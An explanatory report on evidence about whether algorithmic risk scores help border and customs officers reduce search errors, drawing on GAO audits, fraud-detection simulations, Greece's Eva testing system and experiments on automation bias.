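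CBP suspended COMPEX at land ports on 21 March 2020, when the pandemic cut traffic, and reduced it at airports. DHS's *Border Security Metrics Report* (2025) therefore has no estimate of undetected major infractions for fiscal years 2021 and 2022. Officers detected 163,000 major infractions in 2022, 128% more than the average for 2013 to 2019, although fewer people were crossing than before the pandemic. Without COMPEX's random inspections, nobody can tell whether officers became much better at finding violations or there were many more violations to find.

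Even when COMPEX was running, DHS considered its sample too small to estimate how many inadmissible people entered through the ports. CBP was unwilling to enlarge the sample because random searches delay legitimate travellers. DHS also acknowledges that the method assumes full inspections find every infraction. DHS considers this more plausible for customs checks at airports, where inspectors search all the baggage. But the selection is probably closer to random at vehicle lanes, where a computer chooses the vehicles.

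The programme has still not resumed. Officials told GAO that it would not operate in fiscal year 2026 and that they did not know when it would restart (*Department of Homeland Security*, 2026). DHS also has no direct measure of how well secondary inspections detect major violators. CBP says it cannot classify an individual inspection as effective or ineffective, so DHS reports substitutes such as seizures as a share of referrals. If DHS gave its border officers a new score now, it would therefore have no recent estimate of how much they had been missing without it.

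### How Customs improved its searches without an algorithm

The error rate of unaided officers can change. As the previous section noted, Customs made fewer invasive searches and more seizures after changing its rules, without a risk score. Its later figures cover all personal searches of air passengers and show a larger improvement.

GAO's 2000 findings had suggested there was room for improvement. The previous section mentioned the X-rays of Black women, and GAO made the same comparison for other groups and for strip searches. The table below covers US citizens whom inspectors had already chosen to search in fiscal year 1998. It compares each group with white passengers of the same sex, whose value is 1.

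| | Likelihood of strip search | Likelihood that it found contraband | Likelihood of X-ray | Likelihood that it found contraband |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 0.62 | 2.46 | 8.65 | 1.00 |
| Black women | 1.73 | 1.42 | 8.65 | 0.48 |
| Hispanic men | 0.26 | 2.35 | 3.71 | 0.58 |
| Hispanic women | 0.74 | 2.35 | 3.71 | 0.58 |
| Asian men | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Asian women | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.58 |

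Inspectors strip-searched Black and Hispanic men less often than white men, but those searches found contraband more than twice as often. They X-rayed Hispanic passengers nearly four times as often as white passengers, but those X-rays found contraband little more than half as often. Customs welcomed GAO's audit, saying it had found no pattern of discrimination. GAO replied that it had not examined the causes of these differences. Whatever the causes, inspectors were often not searching the people most likely to be carrying contraband.

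At the time, inspectors worked from a handbook list of 43 suspicious signs, compiled from experience and past seizures. GAO sampled 70 search reports and found that the most common reasons for a pat-down were nervous behaviour, arrival from a country known as a source of drugs, and appearance. Thick-soled or bulky shoes accounted for 6% of the reasons. An internal committee concluded in 1999 that a standard list had little value because travel kept changing, and Customs replaced the list with six broad categories.

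The other changes concerned management. From May 1999, inspectors needed a supervisor's approval to pat down a passenger for contraband and the port director's approval to take anyone to hospital for an X-ray. Supervisors had to review each fruitless search with the inspector to learn from it. Customs also retrained its inspectors and began publishing weekly figures on searches by race and sex.

Customs said that searches fell by 70% in a year while finds of drugs and other contraband rose by 23%, according to Associated Press' *Ex-NYPD Commissioner Applauded as Reform-Minded Customs Chief*. The counts in the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Trade and Passenger Processing* (2002) show a similar change, though not exactly the same one:

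| | Fiscal year 1999 | Fiscal year 2000 | First 8 months of fiscal year 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air passengers searched | 23,108 | 9,013 | 6,103 |
| Drug seizures from these searches | 514 | 645 | 736 |
| Seizures per 100 searches | 2.2 | 7.2 | 12.1 |

From 1999 to 2000, Customs searches fell by 61% and drug seizures rose by 25%. The number of searches that found no drugs fell from about 22,600 to 8,400. Customs achieved this by having supervisors question its inspectors' decisions. It did better than the invented score in the previous section, which halved referrals without losing any finds.

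These figures call for caution, though, because they are Customs' own and the Treasury Office of Inspector General did not verify them. They also look less impressive if we count every kind of violation. Customs reported that the share of searches finding any violation rose from 5.7% to 14.0%. If these rates apply to the searches in the table, the number of violations found hardly changed, from about 1,320 in 1999 to about 1,260 in 2000.

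The increase in drug seizures may also partly reflect an increase in smuggling. The count covers cocaine, heroin and ecstasy, and according to the Associated Press, Customs' total seizures of ecstasy rose from 400,000 tablets to more than 9 million in about three years. Because Customs changed many things at once, we also cannot tell how much of the improvement came from supervisors' approval.

The drop in fruitless searches is much harder to explain away. Customs searched about 14,000 fewer passengers in a single year and found roughly as many violations as before, so most of the searches it gave up must have achieved very little.

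A fair test of a score thus has to compare it with well-managed officers. Suppose a port introduces a score and, in the same month, starts requiring supervisors to approve searches and starts telling officers how their referrals turned out. False positives might fall by half even if the score were useless. The officers without the score need the same supervision, training and feedback as those who have it.

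Such management may still have needed much improvement in 2000. Inspectors in Atlanta and at New York's Kennedy airport searched the same share of passengers, 0.018%, but 51% of the searches in Atlanta found a violation, compared with 13.5% in New York. The Treasury Office of Inspector General did not investigate why. The two airports receive different flights, so the gap doesn't measure skill alone, but officials said that the less successful airports regularly sent senior inspectors to learn from the successful ones.

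### Judging faces and behaviour

Officers can choose well overall and still be poor at some of the tasks involved, such as checking passport photos. A criminal can defeat that check with a morph, a photo that blends two people's faces so that both can travel on the same passport.

In a study with 572 participants, border guards saw a document photo next to a trustworthy live image and judged whether the document photo was genuine or a morph. They were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, according to the EINSTEIN Consortium's *Man vs Machine* (2026), a summary by a European research project. Face comparison specialists were right 72.6% of the time. Participants did worse when they saw only the document photo. The most senior document examiners were about 8 percentage points more accurate than the most junior, and practice during the experiment helped only a little.

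*Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (2022), which appears to be the underlying paper, notes that most earlier experiments had tested people without regard to their expertise. It compared 469 specialists, including border guards and passport and visa officers, with 100 people who had no experience of comparing faces. The result is therefore hard to dismiss as one about untrained volunteers. It does come from a test in which participants knew that they were looking for morphs. An officer in a booth has less than a minute for everything and little reason to expect one, and may well do worse. (How officers do when software helps them compare faces belongs to the later section on how they respond to a score.)

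Ordinary impostors, who use a lookalike's passport, are also difficult to spot. David White and colleagues tested Australian passport officers in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014). When the officers compared a photo with a person standing in front of them, they accepted 14% of the photos that showed somebody else. They were no more accurate than students. Some officers were very good, but their accuracy was unrelated to how long they had been in the job. An agency could therefore also reduce these errors without a score, by testing its staff and giving the task to those who are good at it.

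Judging behaviour may be harder still, but in the 2000 audit's survey of customs inspectors at the 15 busiest airports, 98% of respondents said that observing passengers' behaviour influenced their decisions at least moderately. The largest trial of this skill was SPOT, a US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) programme. Its officers watched passengers at airport security checkpoints for signs of stress, fear or deception and picked some for further screening.

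GAO reviewed SPOT in *Aviation Security* (2013), after the TSA had spent about $900 million on it. GAO cited reviews of more than 400 studies, which found that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. It rejected a DHS study that appeared to support the programme, partly because the study's data were unreliable. Referral rates also varied widely between airports, and 21 of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said that some of the signs were subjective. GAO recommended limiting the programme's funding, and DHS disagreed. Given these findings, an agency shouldn't assume that its officers can detect deception from behaviour. But SPOT screened for threats to aircraft rather than for contraband, so the review doesn't rule out that customs inspectors learn something from a passenger's nervousness.

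These results seem hard to reconcile with targeted customs checks being 12 to 16 times as effective as random ones. The difference is probably partly because inspectors did not rely on faces and behaviour alone. Of those who answered the survey, 93% said that specific intelligence about a passenger influenced their decisions at least moderately, and 85% said the same of information about the flight, such as its country of origin. GAO also describes units of senior inspectors at the airports who studied passenger data before a flight landed. They could search a system that combined the databases of Customs, the INS, the State Department and about 21 other federal agencies.

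The officers who worked "alone" in these studies still had their databases and intelligence; they lacked only a risk score. A new score may draw on the same travel records and past seizures that such units already use, and if so it will add less than its accuracy alone suggests. An evaluation that took these sources away from officers to create a clean comparison would hide this overlap and make the score look more useful than it would be at a real port.

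## Building a score that predicts something real

A border agency builds a risk score from records of its own inspections. Those records show only what officers found where they chose to look, and they may contain nothing that distinguishes smugglers from other travellers. If so, the score will be useless however good the software is. An agency has to establish that a score can predict violations before asking whether officers make fewer errors with it, so this section is mostly about prediction.

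### From inspection records to a threshold

The agency starts by choosing an outcome to predict. *GraphFC* (2023), a model for detecting customs fraud, counts only undervaluation as fraud, that is, declaring goods below their real value to pay less duty. A container of correctly valued televisions with cocaine hidden behind them would count as compliant.

Some risk scores are developed without confirmed violations to predict. *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (2025) describes one for trade in chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The software looks for unusual patterns instead, for example in the relation between a shipment's value and its weight. The paper describes the result as a first filter for human reviewers. Such a score measures how unusual a shipment is, and many unusual shipments are legal.

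Next, the agency assembles a table of past inspections. Each row describes one inspected traveller, with the outcome and whatever the agency knew before the officer decided whether to inspect. Apart from the outcome, the table must leave out anything officers learned later, such as whether a dog searched the car. Officers call the dog when they are already suspicious, so a model that uses this information will do very well in tests but be useless at the booth, where no dog has searched the car yet.

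The agency then fits a model, which means finding the weights that best match the recorded outcomes. A common choice is logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of a violation, each x is a feature such as a ticket bought in cash, and each b is a weight. Each feature multiplies the odds of a violation. At the invented border from earlier sections, one traveller in a thousand is in violation, so the odds are 1 to 999. If a cash ticket multiplied the odds by 4 and a particular route multiplied them by 5, a traveller with both would have odds of 20 to 999, or a probability of about 2%. A person writing a screening rule might pick the same two features, but would have to guess how much each matters.

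The agency should test the model on inspections from a later period than the ones used to fit it. Fitting the model to 2024 records and testing it on 2025 records shows whether the 2024 patterns still hold a year later. Testing it on a random sample of 2024 records can't show this.

Finally, the agency sets a threshold. If the port has staff for 20,000 secondary inspections, the threshold is the score of the 20,000th riskiest traveller.

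### When a formula beats an expert

Past research gives good reason to expect a formula to do well. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The rules nearly always did at least as well. In a 2000 review of 136 studies, William Grove and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas clearly beat the experts in a third to a half of the studies and clearly lost in only 6% to 16%.

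Part of the explanation is that a formula gives the same answer whenever it receives the same data, whereas an officer who found drugs in a spare tyre on Monday may be suspicious of spare tyres all week. A formula also takes its weights from thousands of outcomes, more than any one officer will see. Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to formulas when they had interview material, so the conversation at the booth may be a poor way to correct the score.

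Meehl also described a case where the expert should overrule the formula. A formula may predict from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should predict that he won't. Similarly, an officer who can smell cannabis in a car should overrule a low risk score.

The formula's advantage depends on conditions that borders meet only in part:

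- **A stable outcome.** Parole boards do not face prisoners who study the formula. Smugglers change their routes when officers start catching them.
- **Recorded cues.** A formula can't use what nobody has entered in the database, such as a traveller's confused account of the trip.
- **Feedback.** Somebody has to find out whether each prediction was right, and at a border this happens only after an inspection.

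Officers need feedback too, and they seem to learn from it. *Using internal and external sources of information to reduce customs evasion* estimated fraud from gaps between trading partners' statistics and found less of it for products that a country imports often. The paper interprets this as officers learning from many similar declarations. If so, a score may help most with unfamiliar goods, but there will be few past cases from which to build it.

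A field experiment on tax audits found the opposite of Meehl's result. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Senegal let tax inspectors choose half of its annual audits and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm choose the other half. The algorithm's audits detected 89% less evasion than the inspectors' audits and were less cost-effective. Inspectors may have known things about local firms that were not in the data. The trial studied firms rather than travellers, but it is large and recent, and it means an agency can't assume that its formula will beat its officers just because formulas usually do.

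### Selective labels

Another weakness of the records, called selective labels, is that the agency knows the outcome only for travellers it inspected. Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 travellers, and 1% of each group carries contraband. Officers search 900 people from A and 100 from B, picking at random within each group, and find contraband on 9 people from A and 1 from B.

| | Group A | Group B |
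|---|---|---|
| Travellers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Carrying contraband | 100 | 100 |
| Searched | 900 | 100 |
| Violations on file | 9 | 1 |
| Violations on file per 10,000 travellers | 9 | 1 |
| Violations per 100 searches | 1 | 1 |

If the agency treats everyone it did not catch as innocent, a model will rate group A as nine times as risky as group B. If the agency then moves all 1,000 searches to group A the following year, it will find about 10 violators there and none in group B, and the new data will seem to confirm the model.

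Using only the travellers whom officers searched removes this mistake, since the hit rate is 1% in both groups. But group B's rate is based on only one violation in 100 searches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from less than 0.1% to more than 5%.

The data can also make a group look riskier than it is. Suppose 1% of travellers in group B carry contraband, but officers search only those who look very nervous, and 10% of those carry it. If the file doesn't record nervousness, a model will give everyone in group B a risk of 10%, ten times the group's true rate. Testing the model on later inspections won't expose the error, because officers chose those travellers in the same way.

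Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, show when selection does not cause this kind of harm. They study insurers, who also learn about fraud only from the claims they investigate. They prove that an insurer can update its model as if it had picked claims at random if its choice depended only on data it already had and a claim's chance of fraud depends only on its recorded characteristics. This result does not apply when an officer picks a traveller on a hunch because they seem nervous.

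Britain's visa-streaming tool shows how such a loop can arise. From 2015 the Home Office used it to sort visa applications into green, amber and red, partly by nationality, and caseworkers examined red applications more closely. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the campaign group Foxglove challenged the tool in court. They argued that applicants were more likely to be refused if their nationality was on a list of risky ones, and that these refusals then helped to keep the nationality on the list. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court had ruled, and promised to redesign it, but did not accept the allegations.

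A visa refusal, like a refused entry, is an official's own decision. It also prevents anyone from checking whether the decision was right, because a refused applicant never travels and nobody can learn whether they would have overstayed. The Home Office has since adopted other tools. In *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, Chiusi (2026) calls one of them, which prioritises immigration cases, opaque.

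New Zealand's immigration agency piloted a model that ranked people who had overstayed their visas by the harm they might do, to help decide whom to deport first. It dropped the model in 2018 after public criticism. According to *Crossing the Line?*, a Canadian immigration lawyer's blog post (Bellissimo, 2025), such "harm models" used age, gender, ethnicity, immigration status and use of public services. Harm in this sense is hard to measure. For example, someone who has often been to hospital has cost the state money but has not broken a rule. The government dropped the model because of the data it used and its purpose, so we can't judge from this case whether its predictions were accurate.

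### Reserving some inspections for learning

An agency can weaken the loop by inspecting some travellers whom the score rates as low-risk. Statisticians call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which means inspecting the cases with the highest scores. The simplest form is to inspect travellers at random, as in the American programme described in the previous section, and add the results to the data for the next version of the model.

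As a compromise, Revelas and colleagues suggest that insurers pick claims to investigate at random, with each claim's chance of being picked proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. A claim with a 10% probability is then ten times as likely to be picked as one with a 1% probability. In their simulations, this method eventually found the correct weights, while investigating only the highest-scoring claims could fail to find them however many claims the insurer investigated.

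The best evidence from customs comes from African countries that used to inspect nearly all imports. Because the outcome of almost every declaration is known, researchers can simulate what an agency would have learned by inspecting only a few. Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, did this for three countries, which they call M, N and T. They started with one month of data, cut the inspection rate to 10%, and updated a fraud model called DATE every week using only the results of the inspections selected in the simulation. In one version, all inspections went to the declarations with the highest scores. In another, a tenth of the inspections went to declarations picked at random. The table shows the extra duty collected as a share of the maximum possible with the same number of inspections.

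| Country | Share of imports with fraud | Highest scores only | One inspection in ten random |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In countries M and N, exploration made little difference. In country T, the model without exploration failed, even though the number of inspections in its data kept growing. Trade there was changing quickly. For one type of goods, a new country replaced the two main suppliers within a few years. Without exploration, the model was trained only on the results of inspections it had selected, so it had little chance of detecting such changes.

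Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, repeated the exercise with a more common type of model and a fourth country, C. The best share of exploration was 10% in country T, 20% in country C, and zero in M and N. In the last six months of data from country T, the model without exploration found fraud no more often than random selection would have. It did especially badly with new importers, recovering 1.1% of the possible revenue from them. A version that adjusted the amount of exploration to changes in trade recovered 13.2%. Exploration can reduce performance when trade is stable, as in country M, where the same version did worse than the model without exploration.

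An agency can't know in advance which kind of country it is in, but it doesn't need a sophisticated method for choosing exploratory inspections. Kim and colleagues also tried choosing those the model would learn most from, and in combination with DATE this did hardly better than choosing at random.

These simulations assume that officers inspect exactly what the model selects, that full inspections find all fraud, and that importers do not react. But changes in trade also cause problems outside simulations. WCO (2020), a notice from the World Customs Organization, reports that Nigeria's customs service had begun running the organisation's fraud-detection algorithms on live imports at a port near Lagos. Kim and colleagues, who worked with both bodies, say they piloted DATE in a live setting and found that changes in trade could be fatal to its performance.

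Exploration may not work as well for travellers. Country T's fraud rate was 8.2%, so its random inspections would have found thousands of frauds over five years. At the invented border, officers with a score make 20,000 referrals and find 300 violations. If the agency replaced 2,000 of those referrals with random inspections, it would lose up to 30 of the 300 violations and find only one or two violators in the random sample, too few for the model to learn much from. A passenger agency would have to collect random inspections over a long period and from many ports, and each inspection would delay a traveller nobody suspects.

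Customs agencies, unlike passenger agencies, can also compare their records with those of the exporting country. If the exporting country records far more goods leaving for Gabon than Gabon records arriving, someone has probably made a false declaration. *Measuring and improving the performance of customs valuation controls* uses such comparisons to find fraud that Gabon's border checks had missed and to choose firms for later audits. *Predicting Customs Fraud Using Machine Learning and Mirror Analysis in Togo*, published in 2025, combines the same comparison with machine learning and concludes that the two methods improve detection. The gaps can also come from shipping costs or different product codes, so they justify investigation but don't prove fraud.

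### Greece's Eva system

Greece built exploration into a system that selected real travellers. In the summer of 2020, it wanted to find arrivals who had COVID-19 without symptoms, but it could test only about one in six arrivals. From 6 August until the end of October, an algorithm called Eva chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry, including airports, seaports and land crossings. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a 2025 review, found few systems of this type that had solved large problems outside simulations, and singled out Eva.

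Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it worked:

1. Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival. Eva used the travellers' country, region, age and gender.
2. Every week, the software grouped travellers into types, using recent test results to decide which of these details mattered.
3. Every day, it estimated the share of each type who were infected. Where a type had few tests, it drew on the results of other types.
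4. It gave most tests to the types with the highest estimated rates and some to types about which it was uncertain.
5. Laboratories returned the results within 24 to 48 hours, and the software updated its estimates.

Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues explain in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* why Eva did not simply test the riskiest types. After a few days, Greece would have had no recent results for types with moderate infection rates and would have missed any sudden rise in those rates.

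Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers in August and September as the same number of random tests would have found, and 1.36 times as many in October. These figures are estimates, because Greece did not run a random-testing group. Eva selected travellers by type, and the researchers knew what share of each type it had tested. If it had tested a tenth of a type, each infected person it found represented about ten infected travellers of that type. Adding these up gives an estimate of all infected arrivals, which the researchers could use to estimate how many a random sample would have caught. This works only because Eva gave the less risky types some chance of a test. Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021), which summarises the version published in *Nature*, also gives the 1.85 figure.

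The ratio fell in October because there were fewer travellers and Greece could test a larger share of them. Choosing whom to test helps less as that share rises, and doesn't help at all when everyone is tested. Eva's 1.85 is therefore not directly comparable with the ratios of 12 to 16 that American customs inspectors achieved, since they searched only 1–2% of travellers. On the days in August and September that the researchers analysed, Eva tested about 18% of arrivals, so random testing would have caught about 18% of infections and Eva about a third.

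Eva also found more infections than officials would have found by testing travellers according to the cases, deaths or share of positive tests reported by their home countries. In the busy months it found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many. Many governments were using such public statistics to decide whom to admit. When the researchers tried to use them to predict which countries' travellers had high infection rates, four models had areas under the ROC curve between 0.50 and 0.52, where 0.50 is chance.

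This is strong evidence that a score can beat chance at a border even when only about two travellers in a thousand are positive. But Greece had advantages that a customs agency lacks. A laboratory test gives the same kind of result whoever takes the sample, and Greece had its results in two days. Travellers with no symptoms were not trying to hide an infection they didn't know about. Officers played no part in selecting travellers for tests, so the Eva results show how a score alone compares with chance, but not whether a score beats an officer or whether an officer does better with one.

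### Profiling passengers for biosecurity

An Australian study indirectly compares a score with officers. Australia's biosecurity officers look for undeclared food, plants and animal products that could carry pests or disease. (A later section covers the country's scoring of passengers for immigration risk.) In the winter of 2015, staff at Sydney airport examined the luggage of every passenger on one regular flight for about two months. They found undeclared material on 6.5% of the 3,361 passengers. Because staff examined everyone, the data have no selective labels.

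Lane, Gao and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical profiling to predict the biosecurity risk presented by non-compliant international passengers*, used these records to fit seven models. They repeatedly fitted each model to nine-tenths of the passengers and tested it on the rest. The models used age and sex, and a fuller version added citizenship, occupation, reason for the visit and whether the passenger had declared anything. Most of the models predicted about equally well, and the added information improved the predictions. Age, occupation and reason for the visit mattered most.

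The study measures efficiency as the hit rate divided by the hit rate of random selection. Officers scored 1.3, and the fuller models scored up to 50% higher, or nearly 2. If staff could screen 10% of these passengers, random selection would find about 22 of the 218 violators, officers about 28, and a model with the full 50% advantage about 43. Even models that used only age and sex scored above 1.3 when staff screened less than about 30% of passengers.

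The officers' 1.3 came from an earlier survey, in which the department inspected passengers after the normal screening and found a higher violation rate than on this flight. Lane and colleagues assume that officers would have had the same ratio on the Sydney flight. They also compare this single figure with the models at every screening rate, although the ratio for any method must fall towards 1 as staff screen more people. The department had chosen the flight because it had many violations. The tests used passengers from the same two months rather than a later period.

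The result suggests that a simple score could beat Australian officers at this task, but the comparison is not a fair one, and no officer saw the scores. Lane and colleagues ask for larger datasets before anyone uses such models, and recommend screening some low-risk passengers to keep the data current. Agencies do not always keep their methods up to date. Australia was still using a national method it had endorsed in 2011, and had not reviewed since, when CEBRA, the research centre behind the study, set out plans for a better one in its project description *Advanced profiling for air travellers and mail*.

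### Automated lie detection

Passenger records at least contain facts, such as age and occupation. Lie-detection systems are meant to create a new cue by measuring the traveller's face, voice or eyes during an interview, but it is doubtful whether this cue predicts anything.

The European Union funded iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 with pilots in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. Travellers answered questions from an animated border guard through a webcam at home, and software looked for tiny facial movements that supposedly revealed lying. In an early laboratory test with 32 participants, some of whom played deceptive travellers, the software was right about 75% of the time. If it judged 24 of the 32 correctly, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 58% to 87%, so its true accuracy could be only a little better than guessing.

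AVATAR, an American system begun at the University of Arizona, uses a kiosk that interviews travellers and measures signals such as voice and eye movements. Researchers tried it at the Mexican border and with European border guards. Aaron Elkins, one of its developers, told CNBC in 2018 that its accuracy was usually 60% to 75%, and sometimes up to 80%.

That accuracy would be far too low for a border even if it held up. Suppose that every violator at the invented border lies, and the software correctly classifies 75% of liars and 75% of honest people. It would flag 750 of the 1,000 violators and 249,750 innocent travellers, or 333 innocent people for each violator. An agency could combine a weak signal with other evidence, but only if the signal does predict lying.

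There is little theory to suggest that it is. Nobody has found a facial movement that people make when lying and not when they are tired or afraid of missing a connection. People, as the previous section noted, can hardly detect lies from behaviour. A machine might pick up signs that people overlook, but its developers would have to show this with real travellers who have something to lose. Participants who act out a lie in a laboratory provide clean data, because the researchers know who is lying, but they may not behave like smugglers. (What happens when officers can overrule a lie-detection model is a matter for the next section.)

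### Testing the score and the officer separately

Except in Senegal, the results above, both favourable and unfavourable, mostly concern how scores perform without officers. Grove and colleagues likewise compared formulas with experts, which doesn't show what experts do when they can use the formula.

Staff do not always carry out the algorithm's choices. In the Senegalese trial, inspectors were 18 percentage points less likely to conduct an audit if the algorithm had selected it. A customs service would not discover this by testing a model on old records.

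A customs trial in Pakistan tries to measure both how well a risk score ranks shipments and whether it changes what officers do. According to the registration of *Risk Management Software and Customs Enforcement in Pakistan*, the researchers planned to have a computer send 8,400 randomly chosen goods declarations to full inspection, whatever their risk rating. The results would show how well the new risk system ranks shipments, without the problem of selective labels. Separately, the researchers randomly assigned 96 officers to see or not to see the new system's display, to test whether the information changes their decisions. If the system ranked shipments well but the officers who saw its display found no more violations than the others, the problem would be how officers use the score, and refitting the model would not fix it.

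## How officers respond to a score

An officer who sees a score can follow it, ignore it, follow it only when it fits an existing suspicion, or use it to decide whom to question more closely. The same score leads to different errors in each case.

At the invented border from earlier sections, officers working without a score refer 20,000 of 1,000,000 travellers and find 150 of the 1,000 violators. Suppose a score also flags 20,000 travellers, including 250 violators. The officers would have referred 2,000 of these flagged travellers anyway, including 60 violators.

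| What officers do | Referrals | Violations found | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 20,000 | 150 | 850 | 19,850 |
| Refer exactly the travellers it flags | 20,000 | 250 | 750 | 19,750 |
| Refer only flagged travellers whom they also suspect | 2,000 | 60 | 940 | 1,940 |
| Refer everyone they suspect and everyone it flags | 38,000 | 340 | 660 | 37,660 |

Officers who act on a suspicion only when the score confirms it stop far fewer innocent people, but they miss more violations than they would with no score. Officers who stop everyone the score flags as well as everyone they suspect themselves miss the fewest violations but nearly double their false positives.

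An officer can also treat a flag as a reason to ask more questions before deciding. This can reduce both errors if the answers help tell smugglers from tourists. But the officer has less than a minute for each traveller, so extra questions for flagged travellers leave less time for the others, and the officer may miss more of their violations.

A low-risk score can make officers less vigilant. Suppose the score rates 900,000 travellers as low-risk, and 400 of the 1,000 violators are among them. Without the score, officers would catch about 60 of those 400, at their usual rate of 15%. If the rating makes officers half as likely to refer these travellers, they will make about 8,900 fewer needless referrals and miss 30 more violations. The agency's files will show the drop in referrals but not the additional missed violations. Canada's Traveller Compliance Indicator could have this effect because,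 by one account, it flags travellers who match a pattern of compliance.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite other available evidence that it is wrong. It can lead an officer to search someone because of a mistaken flag (an error of commission) or to let a smuggler through because no flag appeared (an error of omission). In algorithm aversion, people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than they are. In selective adherence, people follow advice mainly when it fits what they already believe, for instance about a nationality.

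### Do professionals follow wrong advice?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested both automation bias and selective adherence in the Netherlands. In their first experiment, 605 citizens received a prediction that contradicted other evidence, then made a decision of a kind that citizens sometimes make for public bodies. Participants who believed the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who believed it came from a human expert. This comparison does not show that either group resisted bad advice.

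The second experiment, with 904 citizens, also varied the ethnic background of the person the decision was about. Participants followed the advice more often when it matched a stereotype about that person's group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. A border officer who behaved like this would accept a high score for a traveller from a distrusted group and dismiss the same score for somebody else. False positives would rise in the first group and misses in the second, and the totals might hardly change.

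The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither bias. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities relied on an algorithm that used nationality to make predictions and discriminated against minorities in their decisions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants might have differed from citizens even before the scandal, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

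For a master's thesis, *Can explainable ai mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms*, Selten (2021) gave 124 Dutch street-level police officers advice from a mock algorithm on fencing off the area around a crime, in scenarios involving a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. The officers showed no automation bias, but they seemed more inclined to follow advice that confirmed their own judgement. Explaining how the algorithm had arrived at its advice made little difference.

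However, a sample of 124 could easily miss a modest effect. It is also sensible for officers to weigh advice against their own judgement if that judgement is any good. The danger is that they act on the score only when it matches their own judgement, as in the third row of the table above.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took part in an experiment on identifying aircraft. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or under and had some university education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of a plane's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

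On the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. Both percentages are out of a total that includes trials where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, according to a statistical model.

Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The public changed their answers at almost the same rate in both cases.

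Military training may explain these differences, but Kahn and colleagues did not test its effect directly. The cadets were already better at the task, with 77% of practice answers correct against 52% for the public. They also took the test three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and general knowledge of AI, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

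Kahn and colleagues report that both groups in the same experiment rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this is poor evidence of algorithm aversion. They count everyone who did not change their answer as rejecting the advice, and judging by the number of trials, this seems to include people whose first answer was already right. The experiment did not test errors of omission, so it can't show whether cadets become careless when no warning appears.

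Even experienced professionals sometimes follow bad advice. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports that teachers in one study were more likely to accept wrongly harsh marks when they believed an AI had given them. An officer who accepted wrongly high risk scores in the same way would stop more innocent travellers.

### Overruling a lie detector

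In experiments on lie detection, people rejected accusations rather than accepting them. In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) tested whether people could improve on a machine-learning model that judged whether someone was lying. The journal version (2021) describes 1,640 truthful and deceptive answers that participants had given about their own plans. When judges could overrule the model, accuracy fell to chance. Letting them only adjust the model's output avoided this loss but did not improve accuracy.

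They suggest that truth bias, the tendency to assume that other people are honest, could explain the result. This tendency lowers accuracy in an experiment with many lies. At a border, where violations are rare, it would raise overall accuracy, but an officer who overrode most of the algorithm's flags would also let most smugglers through.

Kleinberg and Verschuere also co-wrote *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025). In the version published in 2026, people followed a highly accurate model more than a less accurate one. But they deviated more from a prediction the more confident it was, especially if it was a prediction of lying. Human involvement either worsened the model's performance or had no effect, partly because participants overestimated how well humans detect lies. Reluctance to accuse someone may also have contributed.

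That reluctance could be stronger or weaker in a real booth. PsyPost's *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* notes that the task was hypothetical, participants had no incentive to be accurate, and they saw only written statements. An officer faces the traveller in person, which may make an accusation more awkward. But sending someone to secondary inspection is routine and does not require the officer to call anyone a liar.

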